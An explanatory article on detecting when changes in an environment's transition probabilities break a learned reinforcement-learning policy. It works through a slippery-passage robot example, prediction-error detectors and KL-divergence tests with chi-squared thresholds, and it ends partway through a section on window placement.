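# Detecting changes in an environment's transition statistics that break a learned policy

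## How a change in the environment breaks a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training fits the policy to how the environment responds at the time, such as how far a robot moves when its wheels turn. If the environment later responds differently, the policy stays the same and may now be a bad one. An agent can guard against this by comparing recent statistics on the environment's responses with older ones and revising its policy when they no longer match.

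A change in the environment can make a learned policy fail completely. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-legged robot to walk in simulation, varying the floor's friction over a limited range, and then tested it on a plastic sheet coated with oil. The policy failed in every trial. It also failed every trial with a 15 kg load on the robot's torso, about 80% of the robot's weight. After the team adapted the policy using data from the new conditions, the robot succeeded in all five trials on oil and in four of five under the load. Five trials are few, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

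### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its states are the situations the agent can be in, and its actions are what the agent can do in them. The transition probabilities, written P(s'|s,a), give the chance of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Each step brings a reward, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of its return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, note that γ may equal 1 in tasks that run in separate episodes, provided the sum is still well defined.

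In *Decision-Making under Non-Stationarity*, Keplinger and Mukhopadhyay illustrate the model with Frozen Lake, a small test problem in which the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. When the agent tries to move one way, it goes that way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

Most methods assume that the transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) never change. Chen and Allen (2025) explain in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* that, under this assumption, a policy that is optimal now remains optimal at every later state, so the agent can learn one fixed rule and keep it. Without the assumption, the best action in the same state may change over time. They tested ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each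 state, in a gridworld whose rules vary with time, and it failed to find the best routes.

Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used *NS-Gym*, a simulation toolkit for changing environments, to measure how much reward a policy loses when the ice in Frozen Lake gets slipperier and the agent isn't told. They trained a deep Q-learning agent on a fixed version of the lake, then changed the chance of moving in the intended direction. The agent's mean reward was 0.91 when that chance was 0.8, 0.66 when it was 0.6, and 0.22 when it was 0.4. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since slippery ice is harder for any agent. But a search method in the same benchmark, built to adapt cautiously, averaged 0.67 on the slipperiest lake, also without notice of the change. A better policy could therefore have avoided most of the first agent's loss there.

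### What changes, and how

A fall in reward is not enough to identify what changed. Wibowo and colleagues divide a single step of interaction into separate factors: where an episode starts, what the agent observes, which action it takes, which state follows, and what reward it gets. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

A worn actuator changes the transitions, because the same command in the same state now leads to a different next state. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) give each robot joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiply the command by it, so a knee with health 0.6 carries out 60% of the policy's command. In their simulations of the two-legged robot Cassie on flat ground, a policy trained on the undamaged robot had a mean return of 14.89 across 1,840 joint-health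 conditions, while a policy that received a running estimate of each joint's health had a mean return of 52.14. A wet floor also changes the transitions, because the same push of the foot carries the robot less far.

A change in rewards does not change the environment's dynamics. For example, the operator of a delivery robot might start to penalize battery use, and the old route would then incur too large a penalty even though the robot moves as before. As long as the policy stays the same, the transition statistics do too, so a detector that monitors only transitions will miss the change.

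Sensor faults are harder to distinguish from changed transitions, because an agent knows the state only through its readings. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) includes a scenario in which the machine moves exactly as before but its readings drift, as they would after a miscalibration or a shift in the camera's viewpoint. Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which an agent first starts on the left with probability 0.7, and later starts there with probability 0.3 while its camera shows a mirror image. The share of "left" observations is 0.7 both times, so the agent sees nothing wrong until it moves and appears to go the wrong way. They leave tracing such a change to its source, from the data alone, as an open problem.

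Conversely, the transitions can change in a way that the sensors barely register. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) includes an episode in which a robot's gripper fingers had worn in a way its camera could not see. A failure monitor that had stopped learning reached a peak score of 0.71, just under its threshold of 0.73, and never raised an alarm, while a version that kept learning raised one after 3.5 seconds. The researchers picked this episode to show the mechanism, so it does not indicate how often such misses occur.

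Finally, the agent may visit different states. A robot that starts from another door, or has learned to avoid a corner, records different places even though the floor responds as before. Wibowo and colleagues attribute a shift in visits after the start of an episode to either learning or a change in one of the factors. In their example, obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The scene is new at every step, but the environment has not changed. It would change if the obstacles began to move two cells at a time. A detector should therefore compare what follows the same state and action, not just how often each state occurs.

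These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, and retraining after every deviation risks teaching the policy to compensate for a machine that is wearing out.

Changes also differ in their timing. In *LLA-MPPI* (2026), a study of rapid adaptation in legged robots, one test locks a leg mid-walk without any fault signal. This change is abrupt, and the moment it happens is the change point. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes the general case as a sequence in which the transition probabilities are P₀ up to time T₀, then P₁ up to T₁, and so on. Such an environment is piecewise stationary, meaning that it is constant between change points.

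Wear usually changes the dynamics more slowly. To imitate the loss of lubricant or the stiffening of a joint, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) changes the dynamics linearly over 200 steps, so the data at the start are almost indistinguishable from normal. Changes can also recur, as when a floor is wet after every cleaning. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models recurring change with a hidden parameter that follows a noisy sine wave and so returns to earlier values. A method that works for one pattern of change may not work for another. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) notes that keeping the entire history may work well when the reward changes slowly but do harm after the effects of actions switch abruptly.

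### A robot, a slippery passage and a detour

For example, a robot might have to cross a building many times a day by one of two routes. The detour always takes 20 steps. The other route is a slippery passage 12 cells long, where the action "forward" can move the robot ahead one cell, leave it in place, or send it back one cell. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor γ is 1, so the return is minus the number of steps, and the best policy takes the route with fewer steps on average.

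| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Advances one cell | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Stays in place | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Slides back one cell | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average advance per step | 0.75 cells | 0.45 cells |
| Average steps through the passage | 16 | 26.7 |
| Steps by the detour | 20 | 20 |

The average advance is the chance of moving forward minus the chance of sliding back, 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 cells per step, so a crossing takes 12/0.75 = 16 steps on average. (The division is exact if a robot at the entrance can also slide back a cell and continue from there.) The robot learns to take the passage because it takes four fewer steps than the other route. Suppose a pipe then starts to leak and the probabilities become (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). The average advance falls to 0.45, and a crossing takes 12/0.45 = 26.7 steps. The two routes take equally long at an advance of 0.6 cells per step,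 so the old policy is now clearly wrong and adds an average of 6.7 steps to each trip.

This robot still gets through on every trip, unlike the robot on oil, which visibly fell over. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) notes that a policy may become either suboptimal or invalid when the environment's parameters change. This robot's policy has become suboptimal, which is easier to overlook than a fall.

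Detecting the change from travel times alone is slow. Even on the drier floor, about 7% of crossings take longer than the detour, and on the wet floor about 20% are still quicker than the detour, so one slow trip is weak evidence of a change. But each crossing also provides an average of 16 or more individual transitions, each of which is direct evidence about the three probabilities.

### Detecting a change instead of relearning all the time

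The detection loop has four stages. First, the agent records each transition as a state, an action and the state that followed. Second, it compares an older reference window of this record with a newer test window, commonly using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, under the first of two probability distributions, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Third, the agent decides whether to raise an alarm. Two samples from an unchanged environment will still differ by chance, so it does this only when the evidence passes a threshold. Fourth, after an alarm, the agent updates the policy and restarts the loop with a fresh reference window. Keplinger and colleagues divide this work between a runtime monitor, which detects changes, and a model updater, which estimates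 the new transition probabilities.

One reason to wait for an alarm instead of learning continually is that the agent loses little by waiting. In *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) compare an agent that switches policy on an alarm with an ideal agent that knows the change point. If the transition probabilities before and after the change are known and no reward exceeds a bound M, they argue, the shortfall is at most about M times the expected detection delay. If the alarm comes three crossings late, the robot loses 20 steps in all. The argument is only a proof sketch, and real agents seldom know the new probabilities beforehand. The algorithm the team runs has to learn them, and it monitors rewards because tracking transitions becomes unmanageable when there are many states.

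Constant learning also has drawbacks. To find out whether the detour has become the better choice, an agent that relies on trial and error must keep trying it, and before the leak each trial wastes four steps. Standard Q-learning avoids this waste by exploring less over time, which leaves it poorly prepared for the change. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026), an alarm resets the exploration rate, so the agent explores heavily only when it has a reason to. A neural network that never stops learning may also forget what it learned about earlier conditions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) calls this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, central to the field. Fresh data can also take a long time to collect. Dai and colleagues needed about 30 minutes of walking, under 20 different policies,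 for each new condition. There is some theoretical support for pausing learning, too. In *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an upper bound on the reward lost to a changing environment is lowest when the agent spends part of the time not updating.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reports an argument that limited computing power can make continual adaptation worthwhile even in an environment that stays the same. The evidence on continued learning alone is mixed. Wibowo and colleagues let three standard algorithms keep learning in a gridworld after its obstacles began to move. DQN returned close to its earlier success rate, while PPO recovered little in the remaining 150 episodes.

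Training for every condition in advance is another way to do without alarms. Dai and colleagues tried this in simulation, with a range of loads and friction wide enough to cover both of their tests. The policy walked on its knees in a deep crouch, which they counted as failure. A second policy, trained on the same range, also inferred the current conditions from its recent movements. It did far better, completing 95% of the low-friction segments without any alarm. This combination of training and inference is a serious alternative to detection when designers can foresee and simulate the changes.

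Sometimes a separate sensor can detect the change directly, as Chen and colleagues note of cars that can sense the weather. With a moisture sensor in the passage, the robot would need much less statistical analysis. Detection from transitions is most useful where no such sensor exists and the changes are abrupt, fairly rare and hard to predict. Slow wear has no single moment of change to detect, so an agent that keeps adjusting in small steps may well do better than one that waits for an alarm.

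## What the agent records: visits, transitions and prediction errors

A detector usually compares only part of the agent's log of states, actions and rewards, and that choice determines which changes it can find. The share of logged steps that consist of a particular transition (s, a, s') is a product of three factors:

share of (s, a, s') = d(s) × π(a|s) × P(s'|s,a)

Here d(s) is the share of steps that start in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy π chooses action a there. Only the last factor, the transition probability, depends on the environment alone. Simpler records mix it with the other two factors.

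### Visits to states

The simplest record is a count of visits to each state. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* surveys earlier approaches, including detectors that compute the KL divergence between the state visits of two periods. These detectors need no model of the transitions. Visit counts show when the agent has reached unfamiliar states, as when a robot slides off its usual path.

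Visit counts also change with the agent's starting point and route. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, built a statistical test for changes in logged data. The test allows both the distribution of states and the policy that collected the data to vary over time, because the long-run value of an action under the best policy depends only on the transition probabilities and the rewards.

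Conversely, each cell's share of visits can stay nearly the same when the transitions change. In the slippery passage, the robot spends about 1/0.75 = 1.33 steps in a typical cell before the leak and 1/0.45 = 2.22 steps after it, and a crossing takes two thirds longer. Because the robot slows down by the same factor almost everywhere, no cell's share of the steps changes by more than 1.6 percentage points. A cell in the middle of the passage accounts for about one twelfth of the steps both before and after the leak.

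A good policy can hide a change in the same way. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, disturbed a simulated cart that balances a pole. The policy corrected even strong disturbances and kept the cart in familiar states, so detectors that look for rare states did poorly. Some gave their highest anomaly scores to the first moments of each episode, which are normal but brief. Delayed readings cause a similar problem in *OOD-RL-Bench*. A reading that arrives up to ten steps late is normal in itself, so it looks wrong only when compared with the actions and states around it.

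Visit counts have one advantage over transition statistics. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that something may push an agent into unfamiliar states where every transition is still predictable. A transition detector would not raise an alarm there, even though the policy may never have learned what to do in those states.

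### Pairs of states and the agent's own policy

A more informative record counts which state follows which. Dividing the count of each pair (s, s') by the number of visits to s gives an estimate of P_π(s'|s), the probability that s' follows s while the agent uses policy π. This is enough to detect the leak if the robot only ever uses "forward" in the passage. But the pairs leave out the action, so the estimate averages over it:

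P_π(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a)

The result changes when the environment alters P or when learning alters π. Suppose the robot has a second action, "full throttle", which makes its wheels spin. On the dry floor this action advances the robot with probability 0.40, leaves it in place with probability 0.35 and sends it back with probability 0.25. A robot that is still learning might try both actions equally often for a while. Its chance of advancing is then 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60.

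| Floor | Actions used | Advances | Stays | Slides back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | "Forward" only | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Dry | Half "forward", half "full throttle" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Wet | "Forward" only | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A robot that experiments on a dry floor therefore produces the same pair statistics as one that drives normally on a wet floor, so more data will not tell the two cases apart. The confusion can also hide a change. If the robot stops experimenting and settles on "forward" just as the pipe starts to leak, its pair statistics do not change.

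Leaving out the action does less harm when the policy is fixed. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* describes a detector that compares sequences of visited states. It first considers an agent that always takes the same action in the same state, so recording the action as well would add no information.

Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, give a weaker justification for what their agent records. Their method, Context Q-learning, stores the state, the reward and the next state, but not the action, and runs a change-point test on these records. They assume that the agent follows a fixed policy, but their algorithm gathers the data while Q-learning is revising the policy. In some problems one might infer the action from the stored reward, but not in the passage, where every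 step gives the same reward.

### Counting the action too

The agent avoids this problem if it counts triples (s, a, s') and compares outcomes only within the same state and action. If N(s,a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and N(s,a,s') is the number of times s' followed, the estimate of P(s'|s,a) is N(s,a,s')/N(s,a). For the experimenting robot on the dry floor, the estimate stays near 0.80 for "forward" and near 0.40 for "full throttle", however often it chooses each action. After the leak, the estimate for "forward" falls to 0.60.

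Recording the action can help even when the policy does not change. As Mittag and colleagues explain, a model that ignores actions has to accept every outcome that any of the usual actions might produce, so it can miss abnormal outcomes within that range. When the robot mixes its two actions on the dry floor, 15% of its steps slide back. Only 5% should after a "forward" command, so a run of slides after that command stands out sooner. Mittag and colleagues found only a small gain in their tests, which they attribute to policies that nearly always chose the same action in a given state.

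Counting triples of state, action and next state spreads the data more thinly than counting pairs of state and next state. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 10,000 possible pairs but 40,000 possible triples. If the agent takes an action in one step out of twenty, evidence about that action accumulates at a twentieth of the overall rate. The counts contain no evidence about actions the agent never takes, and *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) deals with changes that stay dormant for this reason.

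Conditioning on the action also works only if the state includes everything else that affects the transition. If the robot sometimes carries a heavy load and its state leaves this out, the triple counts average over the load, just as pair counts average over the action, and they shift when heavy loads become more common. Li and colleagues suggest building the state from several recent measurements, which helps if those measurements reflect the missing variable.

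### Commanded and executed actions

The log usually records the action the policy commanded, which may differ from what a faulty machine actually does. Mittag and colleagues simulate this with a stuck actuator, where the motor repeats an earlier action while the detector receives only the command.

For example, a faulty motor controller might turn half of the robot's "forward" commands into full throttle. The statistics for "forward" on a dry floor would then be (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the same as after the leak. If the robot logged executed actions instead of commands, its statistics would stay normal, because each executed action would still have its usual effect.

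The commanded action is the better one to record for raising an alarm, because the policy's success depends on what follows its commands. Wibowo and colleagues accordingly treat noise that enters after the policy has issued an action as a change in the transition probabilities. If sensors can detect the executed actions, a separate log of them helps to distinguish a faulty motor from a wet floor after an alarm.

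### From counts to prediction errors

Counting works only if the same states come up again. Joint angles and speeds measured to several decimal places almost never repeat, and rounding them helps only when there are few readings. The simulated runner HalfCheetah, which Mittag and colleagues used in their tests, has 17 readings, so ten bins per reading would give 10¹⁷ possible states. A dynamics model avoids this problem by generalising from similar transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. The detector then records how far off each prediction was.

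The idea predates the use of neural networks to make the predictions. Padakandla and colleagues describe an earlier method, RLCD, that estimates transition probabilities and rewards for each environment it has met and keeps an error score for each set of estimates. It assumes the current environment is the one whose estimates have the lowest error, and starts a new set if all the errors are high. Padakandla and colleagues object that RLCD needs a lot of memory and that its rule for recognising a new environment is hard to interpret.

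If the model outputs probabilities, the natural measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. When a robot that has learned the dry floor's probabilities tries to move forward, the error is −ln 0.80 = 0.22 nats if it moves forward and −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats if it slides back. Over many such attempts, the error averages 0.61 nats on the dry floor and 1.06 nats on the wet one.

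For a continuous reading, a network can predict a mean μ and a variance σ². If s' is the observed reading, the score is, up to a constant, ½ ln σ² + (s' − μ)²/(2σ²). An error of a given size therefore adds less to the score when the predicted variance is larger.

### The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model

A well-known detector of this kind is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

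1. The team trains a policy, runs it for 50 episodes in the normal environment, and sets aside a tenth of the data for choosing an alarm threshold.
2. Five neural networks learn to predict the next state from the remaining data. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own random resample of the transitions. For every reading, it outputs a mean and a variance.
3. While the agent runs, each network draws 200 possible next states from its predicted distribution, which makes 1,000 candidates per step.
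4. The agent acts, and the detector computes the mean squared difference between each candidate and the state that actually followed.
5. The smallest of the 1,000 errors is the score for that step.

Haider and colleagues use the smallest error because one accurate candidate is enough to show that the old environment could have produced the transition. If a wheel sometimes grips and sometimes slips, an average prediction falls in between and is wrong every time, while individual samples can match either outcome. They also tried the mean, the median and the largest error, but the smallest worked best. They note that, with enough samples, the smallest error would approach zero even for abnormal transitions, though they did not see this happen with 200 samples per network.

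PEDM would miss the leak in the passage. A thousand samples from the dry-floor probabilities contain about 800 advances, 150 stays and 50 slides. Whether the robot advances, stays or slides, some sample matches the outcome exactly, so the score is zero both before and after the leak. PEDM is suited to changes that lead to next states that were very rare in the old environment. When a change only alters how often familiar outcomes occur, the agent has to compare frequencies, or average log-probabilities over many steps.

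*DEEDEE* (2025) describes detectors that replace PEDM's networks with generative models of the transitions, and criticises them for needing extensive training and calibration and for being sensitive to model errors. It drops the dynamics model and returns to statistics that take little computation. Mittag and colleagues keep the dynamics model but recommend using a single small network and averaging its log-probability score over the last 20 steps. This method did better than PEDM in their tests.

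### What a large prediction error means

A large prediction error may mean that the environment has changed, but it may also come from a transition that was always noisy, like the one slide in twenty on the dry floor, or from a model that was never accurate in that state. Wibowo and colleagues warn that a gap between a model and its environment does not by itself show that the environment has changed.

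Noise averages out over many steps, but a poor model is harder to deal with. The model learned from states and actions that the old policy favoured. If the agent learns a new route, it enters regions with little training data, and prediction errors rise even though the environment hasn't changed, whether or not the agent records its actions.

One partial remedy is to measure how far each error score lies from its usual value at the same time step. Mittag and colleagues do this because they found that errors tend to grow late in an episode and when a robot touches the ground, even without a fault. They count deviations in both directions, which matters because a change can also make an environment more predictable. If the passage got a rough new floor on which "forward" always succeeded, the average score would fall from 0.61 to 0.22 nats, and a detector that flagged only large errors would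 miss the change.

The researchers also tried a second network that predicts each transition backwards. They reasoned that a transition that is hard to predict in both directions is just difficult, rather than a sign of change. Subtracting the second network's score brought no measurable benefit. They suggest that the comparison with normal values may already have removed much of the effect of that difficulty.

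Disagreement among the networks can look like another way to detect a change, but it measures something else. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the disagreement score for M networks is

(1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

where ŝₘ is the next state that network m predicts and s̄ is the average prediction. The state that actually followed appears nowhere in the formula. The agent could even compute the score before acting. It shows how firmly the training data settle the prediction for this state and action, so it rises in unfamiliar territory. Five models of the dry passage would all put the chance of advancing near 0.80, and would go on agreeing after the leak no matter how often the robot slid back.

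Haider and colleagues tested a related score, the variance over all the sampled next states, and it consistently did worse than scores based on prediction error. They suspect that the networks often make the same overconfident mistake in abnormal states. Disagreement between the networks is still useful for interpreting a large prediction error. If the networks disagree, the agent is probably somewhere new. If they agree, a change is more likely, although the networks may instead share a gap in their training data.

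### Rewards

Rewards take up little storage, one number per step, and they measure what the agent is supposed to maximise. Greenberg and Mannor (2020) monitor only rewards in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, so their detector needs neither a dynamics model nor access to the agent's internals. Rewards within an episode depend on one another and follow different distributions at different times, so standard tests for independent samples are unsuitable. Greenberg and Mannor derive a test for a drop in reward that allows for both properties.

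How much a single reward reveals about a change depends on the task. In the passage, it reveals nothing, and only the length of the whole trip is informative. Some detectors instead monitor the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the current state. This error responds to both rewards and transitions, but it also changes while the agent is still learning its value estimates.

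Rewards can also stay the same when the environment changes drastically. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in theory, but they leave such cases out of their tests. For example, a robot that skids closer to a ledge on every trip earns its usual reward until it falls. Transition records, in contrast, can miss a change that affects only the reward, as with the delivery robot's battery penalty.

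An agent that logs both rewards and transitions can narrow down why its rewards fell. If rewards fall while the policy and the transition statistics for each state and action stay the same, the reward rule has probably changed, or the agent is starting from worse states. If the transition statistics change while rewards hold steady, the change has not yet hurt the agent's performance.

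## KL divergence between two time windows, step by step

To detect a change, the agent keeps two sets of transition counts, one from an older window of data and one from a newer window, and measures how much they differ. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in *On information and sufficiency* in 1951. The calculation is short, but deciding how large the result must be to count as evidence of a change is harder, because two windows from an unchanged environment almost never give the same frequencies.

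### The calculation

1. Fill a reference window with older transitions and a test window with recent ones.
2. In each window, collect the counts N(s,a) and N(s,a,s') for every state-action pair.
3. Divide the counts to get the frequencies P_old(s'|s,a) and P_new(s'|s,a).
4. For every state-action pair that occurs in both windows, compute

   KL(s,a) = Σ P_new(s'|s,a) × ln[P_new(s'|s,a) / P_old(s'|s,a)], summed over the next states s'.

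5. Weight each result by the pair's share of the T steps in the test window, and add them up:

   D = Σ [N_new(s,a)/T] × KL(s,a), summed over the pairs.

The frequencies in the third step are maximum-likelihood estimates. The University of Washington lecture notes *UW STAT 516/491* (2026) give the likelihood of an observed chain as the probability of its first state times the probability of every transition that followed. The observed frequencies maximize this product.

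The weights stop rarely visited pairs from dominating the sum. A pair with three visits can easily have a large divergence by chance, but it makes up only a tiny share of the steps. The agent has to skip any pair that occurs in only one window, because there is nothing to compare it with. If the policy changed a lot between the windows, few pairs may be left.

Suppose the robot's reference window contains 200 "forward" steps on the dry floor, its test window contains 200 on the wet floor, and the counts match the true probabilities exactly.

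| Outcome | Reference window | Test window | new × ln(new/old) | old × ln(old/new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances | 160 (0.80) | 120 (0.60) | −0.1726 | 0.2301 |
| Stays | 30 (0.15) | 50 (0.25) | 0.1277 | −0.0766 |
| Slides back | 10 (0.05) | 30 (0.15) | 0.1648 | −0.0549 |
| Sum | | | 0.1199 | 0.0986 |

The divergence of the new frequencies from the old is 0.120 nats. "Forward" is the only action here, so there is nothing to weight.

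This example treats all 12 cells of the passage as one state and records each outcome relative to the robot's position. A dry crossing takes about 16 steps, so the robot collects 50 visits in about three crossings. If it counted each cell separately, it would need about 38 crossings to collect 50 visits per cell. This saving depends on the floor being the same everywhere. If the leak wets only three of the 12 cells, the pooled divergence is about 0.018 nats, even allowing for the extra time the robot spends in the wet cells.

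### Which distribution comes first

The KL divergence is not symmetric. Averaging under the old frequencies instead of the new ones gives 0.099 nats, as the last column of the table shows.

The new-first version, KL(new||old), is the part of the prediction error that comes from using an outdated model. On the wet floor, a robot that still uses the dry-floor probabilities has an average error of 1.06 nats per step. A robot that knew the wet-floor probabilities would still average 0.94 nats, because the outcomes are partly random. KL(new||old) is the difference, 0.12 nats.

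The two versions also respond to different changes. KL(new||old) puts most weight on outcomes that have become more common, such as the slides, while KL(old||new) puts most weight on those that have become rarer. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends putting the new data first by default, because the practical question is whether the new data have moved away from what the system learned. For a robot that may start to slip or jam, new kinds of outcome are usually the bigger worry.

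KL(new||old) also appears in theory about how much reward an agent loses after a change. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, 2023) gives a performance bound for learning in piecewise stationary environments. One term in the bound is the number of change points times a logarithmic factor, divided by the smallest KL(new||old) among the changes. Halving that divergence doubles the term, because a subtler change takes longer to detect and the agent uses the wrong policy in the meantime.

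### How much divergence chance produces

A short derivation shows how large the estimated divergence is on average when nothing has changed.

Suppose an action has k possible outcomes with true probabilities p₁, …, p_k, the same in both windows, and each window contains n visits. Let x_j be the frequency of outcome j in the reference window, y_j its frequency in the test window, and d_j = y_j − x_j. For small differences,

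y_j ln(y_j/x_j) ≈ d_j + d_j²/(2x_j).

Both sets of frequencies add up to 1, so the differences d_j add up to zero and the first term disappears from the sum. Replacing x_j with p_j, which is close to it, leaves

KL ≈ ½ Σ d_j²/p_j.

A frequency based on n visits has variance p_j(1 − p_j)/n. The windows are independent, so the difference between two frequencies has twice that variance, and the average of d_j² is 2p_j(1 − p_j)/n. Substituting this gives

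average KL ≈ Σ (1 − p_j)/n = (k − 1)/n.

The same approximation also gives the distribution of the divergence. Multiplied by n, the divergence is approximately Σ d_j²/(2p_j/n), the sum of the squares of k roughly normal quantities. Because the differences d_j must add up to zero, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. To limit false alarms to 5% of checks, the detector raises an alarm when n × KL exceeds the 95th percentile of this distribution.

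The passage has three outcomes, so the test has two degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 5.99. With two degrees of freedom, a threshold of c nats gives false alarms in a fraction e^(−nc/2) of checks.

| Visits in each window | Average KL by chance | 5% threshold | Leak detected | False alarms at a fixed threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.12 | a little over half the time | 29% |
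| 100 | 0.02 | 0.06 | about 85% | 8% |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.03 | about 99% | 0.7% |

With 50 visits per window, the threshold for the intended 5% false-alarm rate equals the true divergence between the dry and the wet floor, so the robot misses the leak almost half the time. With 200 visits, it rarely misses the leak. A fixed threshold of 0.05 nats gives the 5% rate only at about 120 visits.

Fixed thresholds are still common. Companies that monitor machine-learning systems often use the population stability index (PSI), which is KL(new||old) plus KL(old||new). By convention, a PSI above 0.10 indicates a moderate change and one above 0.25 a significant change. For data with ten categories, Ba reproduces calibrated 5% thresholds of 0.338 for two samples of 100 and 0.034 for two samples of 1,000. The conventional 0.25 is too low for the small samples and about seven times too high for the large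 ones.

If the windows have different lengths, with n visits in the reference window and m in the test window, the quantity to compare with the chi-squared value is 2nm/(n + m) × KL. This reduces to n × KL when the windows are equal, and to 2m × KL when the reference window is so long that its frequencies are practically exact.

Applying the exact-reference formula when both windows are short doubles the score and raises the robot's false-alarm rate from 5% to 22%. When Ba simulated the corresponding mistake for the PSI, with five categories and 500 observations in each sample, the false-alarm rate rose from about 5% to 32%.

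The chi-squared approximation needs enough data. A common rule is that every outcome should have an expected count of at least 5 in each window. In Ba's simulations with five categories, the false-alarm rate of a closely related test was 5.1% with samples of 500 and 5.8% with samples of 100. The robot's 50-step windows break the rule because they average only 2.5 slides on the dry floor, so the first row of the table is a rough guide.

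Dividing the outcomes more finely makes this problem worse and raises the threshold. *On information and sufficiency* shows that no statistical operation can increase the information in a sample, so merging outcomes cannot raise the true divergence, though the loss may be small. If the robot only records whether it advanced, the true divergence falls from 0.120 to 0.105 nats. The threshold at 50 visits falls much further, from 0.12 to 0.077, because only one degree of freedom is left. The chance of detecting the leak therefore rises slightly, to nearly 60%. Merging "advances" with "stays" would be a bad choice because it reduces the divergence to 0.070.

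A very small threshold lets the detector find changes that don't matter. If the chance of advancing fell from 0.80 to 0.79 and the chance of staying rose to match, a crossing would take only 0.2 steps longer, but with 50,000 visits in each window, the test would nearly always raise an alarm. Ba therefore advises reporting the size of the divergence along with the test result.

### The classical test for Markov chains

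The derivation treats the outcomes of visits to one state-action pair as independent draws. An agent's successive states depend on one another, but under the Markov property, each visit to the pair draws the next state from the same distribution, regardless of the steps between visits.

Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, derived likelihood-ratio and chi-squared tests of whether a chain's transition probabilities stay constant, mainly for data with many repeated observations of the chain. An agent usually has a single long, unbroken record instead. For that case, Billingsley (1961), in *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains*, surveyed methods and developed the limit theory that justifies chi-squared tests.

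Ku, Kupperman and Kullback (1962) soon made the link to the KL divergence in *Tests for Contingency Tables and Markov Chains*, which derives tests for both kinds of data from information theory. Kullback (1974), in *The Information in Contingency Tables*, lists the approximate chi-squared distribution among the general properties of the statistics used in such tests. Reinforcement learning adds actions, so the agent keeps a separate row of counts for each state-action pair instead of one for each state, as in the classical test.

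If the state leaves out something that affects the transitions, such as the robot's load, consecutive outcomes may resemble each other. The frequencies then vary more than the formula assumes, and false alarms become more common.

NeuroKit2, a Python package for physiological signals, can split a sequence of states into non-overlapping windows and test whether they come from the same chain. Its default window of ten states contains only nine transitions, far too few for a chi-squared approximation. *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* (2013) warns that this approximation often fails when data are scarce and offers exact tests based on random simulation. For two windows, an agent can also find the threshold with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data between them.

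### Where to put the windows

Two layouts are common. In one, a fixed reference window holds data from a period when the policy worked well, and the detector compares each new test window with it. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a study of false alarms, uses this layout for 30 days of simulated monitoring, with daily batches of 50 to 500 samples. In the other, two adjacent windows slide forward together, so the detector compares the latest data with the data just before them.

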